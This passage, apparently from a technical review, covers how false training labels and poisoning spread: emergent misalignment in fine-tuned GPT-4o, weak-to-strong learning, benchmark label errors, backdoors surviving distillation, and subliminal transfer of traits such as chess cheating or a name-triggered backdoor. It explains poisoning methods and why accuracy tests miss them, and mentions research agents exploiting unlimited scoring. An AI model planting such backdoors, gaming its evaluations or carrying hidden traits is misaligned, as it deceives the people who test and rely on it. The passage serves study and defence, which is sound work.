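To find out why the effect spreads, Wang and colleagues split GPT-4o's internal activity into features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that making the model more like a bad character is an easy way to reduce the loss on wrong answers. The character's other habits then appear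 too. Similarly, the digit classifier trained only on wrong labels learned to avoid the correct digit. In both cases, a general tendency to answer wrongly fits every label.

This kind of misalignment was easy to reverse in one test. Wang and colleagues retrained the model that had learned from insecure code, using 35 updates of four secure code examples each. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Retraining on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5% in the same number of updates. They summarised the result as 200 harmless examples fully suppressing the misalignment. They did not report the same test for the models trained on wrong advice. On a broader set of questions, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original level after 180 updates, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

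Mixing in correct answers from the start also helps. With 6,000 training examples, Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it took 75%. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar test on GPT-4o. The table gives the share of harmful answers to questions unrelated to finance after training on financial advice:

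| Wrong answers in the training data | Obvious errors | Subtle errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 50% or less | 0% | 0% |

Models trained on wrong code gave no harmful answers to such questions, whatever proportion of the code was wrong. In Ouyang and colleagues' tables, 3% of the model's programming answers were poor or dangerous after training on 10% wrong code, compared with 4% for the original GPT-4o. This doesn't support their warning that 10% incorrect data causes a dramatic drop in performance and safety. With 90% wrong code, 49% of the programming answers were poor or dangerous.

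### Disbelief or closeness of fit?

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that many comparisons between datasets overlook settings such as the learning rate. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the loss on the training data fell. They also trained one model on risky financial advice with many learning schedules, but found none that fitted the data equally well with meaningfully less misalignment. On 320 questions about harmful topics, the correlation between training loss and alignment score was 0.84.

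An answer that the model strongly disbelieves has a large residual, as in the spam filter, so it may change the weights more. This could explain part of the link between disbelief and misalignment. Zhang and colleagues did not measure belief, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not compare their datasets at equal training loss.

Training on true answers may also cause some misalignment. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted on a question-and-answer site. Even the most upvoted answers caused broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted answers to the same questions. In Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiments, the controls trained on correct answers stayed near the original rate of misalignment, but the model had written those answers itself. Training on answers written by other people may change the model's style more.

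Both explanations could be partly right, and an experiment could separate them by varying disbelief and fit independently. Researchers could train models on labels with different grades of wrongness, then compare them once each has fitted its data equally closely, or once its weights have changed by the same amount. If misalignment still increased with the grade, disbelief would matter in its own right. They could also train on a single grade at several learning rates and measure the retained belief each time. If misalignment varied with the loss while belief stayed constant, that would support Zhang and colleagues' explanation.

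Such an experiment would also have to keep the form of the answers constant. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that rewriting advice as coding tasks, or coding tasks as advice, significantly lowered misalignment with the content unchanged. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that an apparent pattern in how models become misaligned and recover depended largely on the length of the training answers.

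### Students that beat their teachers

Prior knowledge can also protect a model from false labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained small language models on correct labels, had them label new examples, and then fine-tuned much larger models on those imperfect labels. The larger models almost always became more accurate than the small ones.

To measure the improvement, Burns and colleagues calculated the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

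(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on 22 language tasks. On ChatGPT's preference data, students recovered only about 10% of the gap, so their prior knowledge protected them much less from faulty preference labels.

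The students still copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes, even though they had more capacity to memorize them.

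Burns and colleagues improved the results by adding a loss term that rewards the student for confident predictions, including those that contradict the labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term helped less, or did harm, when teacher and student were close in size.

This seems to happen because the teacher's labels show the student which task to perform, and pretraining supplies much of the ability to perform it. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves in a simple model that a student can learn a task's easy features from the teacher and use its own pretraining for the hard ones. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the improvement eventually stops at a level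 set by the teacher's bias.

A later experiment shows how much the student may contribute. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate whether each of the teacher's labels was correct, based on the teacher's internal activity, and kept only the labels with the highest scores. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions.

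| | OLMo2-13B student | Qwen3-14B student |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before fine-tuning | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Trained on randomly chosen teacher labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Trained on labels with high scores | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Trained on correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Both students were far better than their teachers before training, so outperforming them afterward means little by itself. It is more surprising that selected labels from such weak teachers worked almost as well as correct ones. But Uzunoğlu and colleagues needed correct labels for questions from another test to train the scoring network.

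In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents to search for better methods on a set of preference data. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning four older methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap, while the agents recovered 97%. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which made the test easier to exploit.

One of the agents' methods used the same reasoning as the Bayes calculation above. It estimated how often the teacher was wrong on different kinds of example and combined each label with the large model's own judgement. This recovered 78% of the gap. When Wen and colleagues tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The model's own preferences, at least as they measured them, were too weak to correct the labels.

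### What "trust" still means

Ordinary fine-tuning trusts a false label in the sense used so far, whatever the model learned in pretraining, but this does not mean the model will represent the label as true. Qwen3.6-27B gave the false answers to open-ended questions but still favoured the true ones in multiple choice. The student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments often gave the true answer despite the false label.

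Which of these happens probably depends on the pattern of errors as well as the model's prior knowledge. A weak teacher's labels are often right, so a model can match many of them by doing the task properly. When every label is false, as in the five-grade experiment, the model can match them only by giving wrong answers.

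## Why a model trained on false labels can pass its tests

Many of the attacks described so far barely changed the model's score on ordinary test examples. Backdoors have little effect on the score because ordinary test examples don't contain the trigger. But false labels can also damage a model's answers on ordinary inputs without lowering its score much. This happens when the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels, or when the damage is limited to a group so small that the average hardly changes.

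### When the test labels contain the same error

Developers usually collect one set of labelled examples and hold part of it back for testing, as the company did with its 200 emails. Suppose 20 of those emails are newsletters that the staff want, but the employee who labels the mail marks every newsletter as spam. The company compares two filters that both get 170 of the other 180 emails right and differ only on newsletters.

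| Filter | Score on the employee's labels | Score on correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks newsletters | 95% | 85% |
| Lets newsletters through | 85% | 95% |

The test ranks the worse filter first. Testing on more emails labelled by the same employee would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

Random errors in the test labels do less harm. If a share r of the labels is flipped at random between two classes, a model with true error d disagrees with a share r + (1 − 2r)d of the labels, by the formula given earlier. For r = 10%, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 86%, and one with a true accuracy of 85% scores 78%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still scores higher. The formula assumes that the model's errors are independent of the errors in the labels, and training on labels from the same source breaks that assumption.

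In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) checked the labels in a standard collection of 400,000 scanned pages, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. The pages come from lawsuits against tobacco companies, and the collection's creators never published definitions of the categories. Larson and Leach wrote their own, and seven students spent about two years checking every page against them. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong or fitted the page no better than another label would. The rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters. The errors also followed a pattern, with memos making up 84% of the 3,878 "letters" that the reviewers moved to another category.

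The reviewers changed the labels of 1,166 of the 40,000 test pages to a different category. The corrected test set leaves out 3,553 pages that have no single clear category. LayoutLMv3, a neural network that takes both the text and the image of a page as input, was trained on the original labels. It gave the old label for 75.8% of the relabeled pages and the corrected one for 15.7%. The table compares it with a simple linear classifier using word frequencies and image features.

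| Training labels | Test | LayoutLMv3 | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original labels | 94.8% | 93.1% |
| Original | Corrected labels | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Corrected | Corrected labels | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| Original | Pages from other sources | 83.7% | 89.8% |
| Corrected | Pages from other sources | 97.2% | 97.3% |

LayoutLMv3 led by 1.7 points on the original labels, but correcting the test labels removed the lead. Most of the harm from training on false labels also did not show up on the original test set. Retraining on corrected labels raised LayoutLMv3's accuracy on 1,002 pages from other sources by more than 13 points, almost entirely because of handwritten pages. Models trained on the original labels recognised 16–31% of the handwritten pages, compared with 93% for models trained on the corrected labels.

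A model called LayoutLLM has the highest published score on the original labels, 98.8%. By Larson and Leach's definitions, 3,677 of the test labels name a category that the page doesn't belong to. At 98.8%, LayoutLLM disagreed with only 480 test labels, so it must have reproduced at least 3,197 of the false ones. Memorization probably helped, since about 35% of the test pages have a copy or near-copy in the training set. A model that followed Larson and Leach's definitions perfectly could not have scored much above 90%, though whoever assigned the labels may have had other definitions in mind.

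Language-model benchmarks can pass errors on in the same way. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) examined about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks and found wrong answers that later benchmarks had copied unchanged from older datasets. On preference questions, one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the labels that the paper's method had flagged as probably wrong, compared with 38% for other reward models. Skywork's model may have trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the training data are not public.

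### How many "errors" are errors in the labels

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller made the first systematic count of label errors in test sets, across ten widely used datasets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five paid workers checked each flagged example selected for review, confirming about half of the errors. The error rate averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to about 10% for a set of quick sketches. The average is a minimum because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm didn't flag.

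Correcting the labels left the ranking of models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 unchanged. But the larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often, and Northcutt and colleagues calculated that moderately more label errors would have reversed some rankings. On ImageNet, six percentage points more mislabelled test images would have put the smaller ResNet-18 ahead of ResNet-50.

Their figure for ImageNet was about 6%. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a new annotation of all 50,000 validation images and puts the figure at about 12%. A third of the images show objects from more than one class. The new labels raised the accuracy of supervised classifiers by at most 1.2%, but raised that of multimodal language models, which take both images and text, by 5–6%. One would expect this if the supervised classifiers had learned the habits of the original labellers. Larson and Leach's results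 show a similar pattern. Correcting the test labels raised the scores of models that had never trained on the collection by about 3 to 6 points, while models trained on the original labels gained about 2 points at most, and two lost a little.

Wrong labels make up a much larger share of the answers that strong models supposedly get wrong. As a model improves, its real errors become rarer, but the false labels stay where they were. Three audits from late 2026 looked at such failures:

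- Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the new ImageNet annotation to check images that classifiers miss, including those in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built from images that an earlier model could not classify.
- Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt.
- *From Small to Large* (2026) had an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the answer keys of medical questions. A second reviewer, with instructions to defend the key, then re-examined each objection.

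| Failures examined | Share with a faulty label or question |
|---|---|
| ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers missed (Guo) | 61% |
| Best model's errors on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard (Guo) | 51% |
| UGPhysics, undergraduate problems (Ansari and colleagues) | 18 of 22 |
| Medical questions that all 12 models missed, with at least 8 agreeing on another answer (*From Small to Large*) | 59 of 94 |

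These are shares of the models' failures, not of all the questions in a benchmark. For instance, removing every medical question whose answer key was rejected raised each model's accuracy by only two to three points and hardly changed the ranking.

Some failures come from the scoring program instead of the label. Across three physics benchmarks drawn from public sources, Ansari and colleagues blamed the model for only 4 of 152 failures. On two of the three, most of the other failures were correct answers that the program had not recognised, such as P/(3√6) where the key had √6P/18. Their results on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, separate label errors from scoring errors more clearly, because the grader stayed the same throughout. After experts corrected 29 problems or their answers and dropped one problem, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

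For preference labels, even the number of errors is uncertain. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of the 8,552 test pairs in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset used in the label-flipping experiments above. One of three AI judges confirmed 191 wrong labels, but all three agreed on only 38.

### A small group in a large average

A test set with perfectly correct labels can also miss the damage. Let b be the share of test examples that belong to some group, such as one rare disease. Overall accuracy is a weighted average:

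accuracy = (1 − b) × accuracy on the rest + b × accuracy on the group.

If an attack changes only the model's answers on the group, the first term stays the same. Accuracy then falls by b times the difference between the group's accuracy before and after the attack. Since the group's accuracy cannot go below zero,

fall in accuracy ≤ b × clean accuracy on the group.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to pick out urgent scans. Of 100,000 scans, 2,000 are urgent. When trained on correct labels, the model flags 90% of the urgent scans and correctly leaves 95% of the others unflagged. One condition accounts for 500 of the urgent scans, and an attack on the training labels cuts the model's detection rate for that condition from 90% to 10%.

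| | Clean model | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Missed scans with the targeted condition | 50 | 450 |
| Missed scans with other urgent conditions | 150 | 150 |
| All missed urgent scans | 200 | 600 |
| Share of urgent scans caught | 90% | 70% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.9% | 94.5% |

The number of missed urgent scans triples, but accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, within the bound of 0.45 points (0.5% × 90%). Accuracy is a poor measure here because a model that never called a scan urgent would score 98%.

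A real test set would probably be much smaller. Among 2,000 scans, about ten would show the targeted condition, and the attack would change about eight answers. Chance alone typically moves an accuracy estimate from that many scans by about half a percentage point, so nobody would notice the attack's effect.

The same problem is more extreme in medical language models, because a benchmark may contain few or no questions about a planted false claim. If there are none, b is zero. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that GPT-4o scored about the same on three standard sets of medical questions whether its fine-tuning data were poisoned or clean. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review, cites a poisoning study in which small amounts of medical misinformation made models give more harmful answers, though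 they could still do well on common benchmarks. The review concludes that benchmark scores should not be the main evidence of safety, and recommends testing models with deliberate misinformation and comparing their answers with biomedical databases.

### The trucks that sounded like cars

*Poisoned Acoustics*, the study of vehicle recordings mentioned earlier, uses the bound to explain why an attack did not change the model's accuracy. After the attack labeled 48 truck recordings "car", the model classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars, and its accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The bound is arithmetically correct, but the study's figures are inconsistent with each other.

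Trucks make up 2.7% of the recordings. Suppose the clean model recognised trucks about as well as vehicles in general, 87.6% of the time. After the attack it recognised at most 4.3% of them. Overall accuracy should have fallen by 2.7% of 83.3 points, or about 2.2 points. *Poisoned Acoustics* gives a similar estimate, 2.9 points, and says that such a fall would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between training runs. The reported fall is zero to the nearest tenth of a point.

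If the attack affected only trucks and changed accuracy too little to show after rounding, the same calculation implies that the clean model recognised at most about 8% of trucks. It may already have been calling most of them cars. Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings, so a model that always answered "car" would have that accuracy, only 3.2 points below the clean model's, and would call every truck a car without any attack.

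Two other results fit this explanation. Flipping more labels made no difference, with success rates of 95.7%, 94.9% and 95.7% for 48, 96 and 192 flips. Adding a trigger to the recordings made no difference either. *Poisoned Acoustics* calls the second result a new phenomenon, in which a rare class makes the trigger redundant, but a clean model that couldn't recognise trucks would produce the same result.

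The study gives the clean model's success rate as "≈0%". Unlike the figures for label flipping, this one has no confidence interval, and the study reports no results by class to support it. Even if the figure is right, it shows only that the clean model didn't call trucks cars. The model could have been calling them buses, in which case the attack replaced one wrong answer with another and accuracy stayed the same. The attacked model may also have improved on other vehicles by just enough to offset any accuracy it lost on trucks.

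The condition with 192 flips has another problem, because the attack relabels truck recordings from the training set, which has only about 182 of them. The percentages seem to be shares of the whole collection of about 9,600 recordings. If the other classes were split in the same way as trucks, the training set has about 6,700 recordings, and 48 flips are 0.7% of it, not 0.5%.

The attack may still have worked. Flipping 48 of 182 truck labels, about a quarter, could well damage a small class. But the attack's effect is the error rate after the attack minus the same error rate in a clean model. Without a reliable error rate for the clean model, the attack could account for almost all of the 95.7% or hardly any of it. Dey and Islam made this comparison in their test of label-only backdoors.

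### What each check can find

Results by class would have answered the question about the trucks. At the hospital, they would show that the share of urgent scans caught fell from 90% to 70%. Results by class are less useful when the targeted group is a small part of its class, because the same bound applies within the class. If the targeted condition accounted for only 50 of the 2,000 urgent scans, the share caught would fall from 90% to 88%. The hospital would need results for each condition, and enough scans of each condition to measure them.

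Results by class still depend on the test labels. Suppose the attacker reaches the hospital's archive before anyone divides it into training and test data, and changes the label of all 500 scans with the targeted condition to "not urgent". The attacked model behaves as before, but the hospital now scores it against the false labels:

| | Clean model | Attacked model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scans labelled urgent that it catches | 90% | 90% |
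| Accuracy on the archive's labels | 94.5% | 94.9% |
| Accuracy on correct labels | 94.9% | 94.5% |

The results by class look normal, and the attacked model scores higher than the clean one. To find the damage, the hospital needs labels that the attacker could not change, such as those from radiologists who read the scans again without seeing the old labels. Thirty scans with the targeted condition would be plenty, since a clean model should catch about 27 of them and the attacked one about three. A random sample would need about 6,000 scans to include 30 with that condition, so it takes less work to select scans using a record other than the labels, such as the patient's final diagnosis.

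Relabeling only the examples that the model got wrong, as Ansari and colleagues did on four of their six benchmarks, finds correct answers marked as errors but misses false answers marked as correct. In the hospital's archive, it would miss all 450 missed scans, because they count as correct. When Guo added newly found classes to the accepted answers on ImageNet-Hard and kept the old ones, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When Guo accepted only classes actually present in the image, and scored only images that had any, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. In this second comparison, the model gained credit for 26% of its supposed errors and lost credit for 13% of its supposed successes, in which it had named an object that was not in the picture.

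## How false labels reach later models and decisions

The attacked triage model described earlier passes the hospital's accuracy test, so the hospital starts using it. The error can then spread in four ways. Another team may train on the same labels, fine-tune the model's weights, or use its answers as labels. The hospital may also act on the model's scores and later train on records of those actions.

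| Route | What the next model receives | What weakens the error | What preserves or strengthens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | The false labels | A corrected copy | Missing records of how the labels were made |
| Same weights | The planted behaviour | Training that contradicts it | Training that never touches it |
| Model's answers | Those answers, as labels | Correct labels mixed in | Heavier reliance on the answers |
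| Model's decisions | Records of what people did | Independent checks | Cases that nobody re-examines |

### The same labels in a new training run

A false label in a shared dataset reaches every model that trains on it, much as wrong answers in older benchmarks carry over into newer ones. False labels made to attack one model can also work on models with a different design, as those in the FLIP attack did.

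A correction spreads less easily than a false label, because the maintainer can fix only the original and other teams keep their old copies. Those teams may also know little about how the labels were made. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and East and West Africa, who worked in areas such as health, farming and wildlife protection. About a fifth had run into trouble because of poor documentation between organisations. One clean-energy developer had to guess missing details of some timestamps, and power-plant readings were matched with satellite data from the wrong times. Such a pairing can be false even if both records are accurate. A team collecting ocean data later saved a large part of its dataset because its detailed field notes included the time of a lunch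 break.

### Fine-tuning a model that already has the error

Suppose a planted footer phrase has a weight of −5 in the spam filter. A spam message with a total of 2.2 would normally get a spam probability of 0.9, but adding the phrase lowers the total to −2.8 and the probability to 0.06. A second company then fine-tunes the filter on its own correctly labelled mail. None of that mail contains the phrase, so the phrase's weight stays at −5.

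Many training runs also shrink every weight slightly at each update. If they shrink it by 0.01%, the phrase's weight falls to about −1.8 after 10,000 updates, and the message's spam probability recovers to 0.59. The weights of ordinary words don't fade this way, because the new mail keeps training them. A correctly labelled spam message that contains the phrase would raise the phrase's weight much faster, by 0.47 in a single update with a learning rate of 0.5.

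Similarly, the language-model backdoors described earlier faded slowly when the models were trained further on unrelated clean text, and quickly when the new examples contradicted them. An inherited error has even less chance to fade if developers freeze most of the model's layers.

### A model's answers as labels

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is often smaller and cheaper to run. It usually starts from its own weights, so it can learn about the teacher only from the teacher's outputs on inputs the developer chooses. For example, a new spam filter trained on the old filter's labels would start with a weight of 0 for the footer phrase. If the old filter labelled only mail without the phrase, that weight would stay at 0 and the new filter would not have the backdoor.

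Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, saw this happen on ImageNet when they planted backdoors in a teacher and then distilled it on clean images. They also tested their own method, which finds a pattern that already occurs in a few per cent of the training images and relabels those images as the attacker's class, without adding an artificial trigger. Because the pattern also occurs in clean images, the student repeatedly sees how the teacher responds to it during distillation.

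| Backdoor | Success in the teacher | Success in the student |
|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* (patch) | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| Blended image | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Reflection | 97.7% | 0.8% |
| Natural pattern in one corner | 99.95% | 96.2% |
| Natural pattern in the image's frequencies | 100% | 96.7% |

The natural-pattern backdoor also worked after distillation on photographs from a different collection. But when the researchers distilled on 50 ImageNet classes that did not include the attacker's class, its success rate was 0%. The backdoor lowered the teacher's accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points. In these tests the attacker controls all of the teacher's training, though the backdoor needs only changed labels.

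Other backdoors are designed to survive distillation despite their artificial triggers. *BackWeak* (2025) describes one and finds that it transfers more strongly the more the student relies on the teacher instead of the ground-truth labels. The paper calls this reliance α. A simple version of the loss gives the teacher's output a weight of α and the recorded label a weight of 1 − α. Suppose a teacher gives a cat photograph a 0.95 probability of being a dog, and the recorded label is the correct "cat". If both parts of the loss are cross-entropy, the loss is lowest when the student gives "dog" a probability of 0.95α. That is 0.67 for α = 0.7 and 0.29 for α = 0.3, so the student can still learn to favor "cat" if the developer gives the correct labels enough weight.

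A clean teacher can also produce false labels. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the attacker leaves the teacher unchanged and poisons the distillation data with manipulated images that the teacher already misclassifies. The student learned a backdoor when these images made up 10% of the data.

### Labels that a model gives itself

In semi-supervised learning, the developer labels a few examples, and the model itself guesses labels for a much larger unlabelled set while it trains. These guesses are called pseudo-labels. In one method, UDA, a guess counts as a label once the model's confidence passes 0.95.

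*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) describes an early attack on models that train on their own guessed labels. The attacker cannot label any images, but adds a series of unlabelled ones that blend gradually from a correctly labelled picture of the class the attacker wants the target to be given into the target picture. The model first learns the labelled picture. It then gives the same label to the most similar blend, trains on that guess, and gives the label to the next blend. In one run, the model learned the labelled picture within about ten passes through the data, and the false label reached the target at around the 80th.

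Across three image datasets and three training methods, the attack succeeded in 67% of runs when the added images made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data (about 50 images for CIFAR-10), and in 91% at 0.5%. Accuracy on other images didn't change.

More accurate methods were easier to attack, probably because they learn more from the unlabelled data. The attack rarely worked on older methods with an accuracy of about 60%. Using more correctly labelled images made the attack less successful in some cases. On CIFAR-10, the attack on MixMatch succeeded in five of eight runs with 40 labelled images and in one of eight with 4,000. The attack on FixMatch succeeded in seven of eight runs with either number of labelled images.

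The attacker had an advantage when training continued from a model whose weights they knew. Carlini trained a model on half of the unlabelled images, gave the attacker its weights, and then continued training on the other half, with 0.1% of that half poisoned. The attacker could use the weights to start the series from an image much closer to the target, and the attack succeeded in eight of ten trials.

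### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation removed the *BadNets* backdoor because the clean images gave the student no information about the trigger. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up another model's trait from data that doesn't mention it, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student often named the teacher's animal when asked for its favourite. No label in such a dataset is false, since any number is an acceptable continuation.

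The effect appeared when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model. A toy network suggests why. Suppose its score for some number is a × u and its score for "owl" is b × u, with all three weights starting at 1. The teacher's u has changed to 1.5, so both of its scores are 1.5. If the student can change only u, matching the teacher's number score raises u to 1.5, which also raises the student's owl score to 1.5. If the student's owl score depended on a different weight instead of u, the student could match the number score without acquiring the preference for owls.

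Most of the numbers seem irrelevant to the transfer. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the transfer to the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Leaving those positions out of the loss mostly removed the transfer.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor can pass in this way. They trained a teacher model to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, then trained student models on number sequences the teacher had generated.

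| Prompt | Teacher answers in French | Students answer in French |
|---|---|---|
| Female name | 95.5% | 23.5% |
| Male name or no name | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The three students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% after learning from the teacher's probabilities for each next token and from the half of its answers that were most characteristic of it. A student trained only on the numbers needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and reached 17.0% at best. In another experiment, students of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

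More training data can strengthen the trait a student model picks up from its teacher. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a teacher with a malicious system prompt write unrelated examples. Its students gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of test prompts after training on 10,000 examples, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control student. Small datasets could also blur the trait, so that a teacher that loved tigers produced a student that preferred lions. As the dataset grew from 1,000 to 40,000 examples, the number of animals that stood out from all the alternatives rose from 2 to 14 of 16. A developer who checks only a small pilot dataset might therefore miss a trait that appears at full scale.

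Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits its complexity. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model, it mentioned them in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. At rank 32, removing the system prompt reduced wolf mentions from 50.4% to 12.9% of answers.

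The toy network partly explains this. A student that can change both a and u can match the number score with each at about 1.22, so its owl score rises only that far. This doesn't explain why very low ranks also fail. All the students in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments used LoRA, so their results are compatible with this account. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that preferences can pass between model families through filtered, ordinary-looking answers, so the need for a shared base model is also less certain than it first seemed.

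### From a score to a decision

A model's score usually affects people only when someone compares it with a cut-off. Suppose the hospital flags every scan with a score of at least 0.5, and false labels lower the total behind each score by 0.5.

| Score before | Score after | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.70 | 0.59 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.55 | 0.43 | Yes | No |
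| 0.30 | 0.21 | No | No |

Only the third decision changes. The other scans' scores stay on the same side of the cut-off despite the error, but a difference of 0.12 moves the third scan's score across it and changes whether that scan gets an urgent reading. The harm from a small shift therefore depends on how many cases lie close to the cut-off. UDA's 0.95 threshold has the same effect during training, because a small change in confidence near the threshold can determine whether a guess becomes a label.

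Some cut-offs depend on rank. A programme with room for 3% of patients takes those with the highest scores, whatever those scores are. The same patients are selected if every score falls by the same amount, but if only one group's scores fall, some of its members drop below the cut-off and other patients take their places.

### Health costs as a label for health needs

The best-documented case of this kind involved no attacker. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply models of this type to about 200 million people a year. The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital.

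The programme was meant for patients with complex health needs. The model's label was each patient's total medical cost in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically, and the hospital referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

The model predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. With the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care such as transport and time off work, and to discrimination and mistrust. The model did not use race as an input, but it learned the spending gap from the labels.

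To estimate the effect on decisions, the researchers simulated a fairer cut-off. They replaced the healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No retrained model produced the second figure. When the researchers did train new models on different labels, the change was smaller, though still large:

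| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

As with the clicks on the "report spam" button, the records were presumably accurate, so an audit would not have revealed the problem. The error was also systematic, so adding data from more patients would not have averaged it out. The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect label too, because a mild illness counts the same as a severe one.

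In both this case and the attacks described earlier, training reproduced the labels, and testing against the same kind of label revealed no problem. However, the label here was wrong for its purpose across the whole dataset, whereas most of those attacks change a small part of it. The case also does not show how many labels an attacker would need to change, or whether anyone could produce such a pattern without being noticed.

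### When decisions become the next labels

In the triage example, the attacked model misses 450 of the 500 scans with the targeted condition. Suppose the hospital records every unflagged scan as "not urgent" unless someone re-examines it, and staff re-examine only 20% of the missed scans. The hospital's own routine then puts the other 360 into the next training set with a false label, although the attacker changed labels only in the first set.

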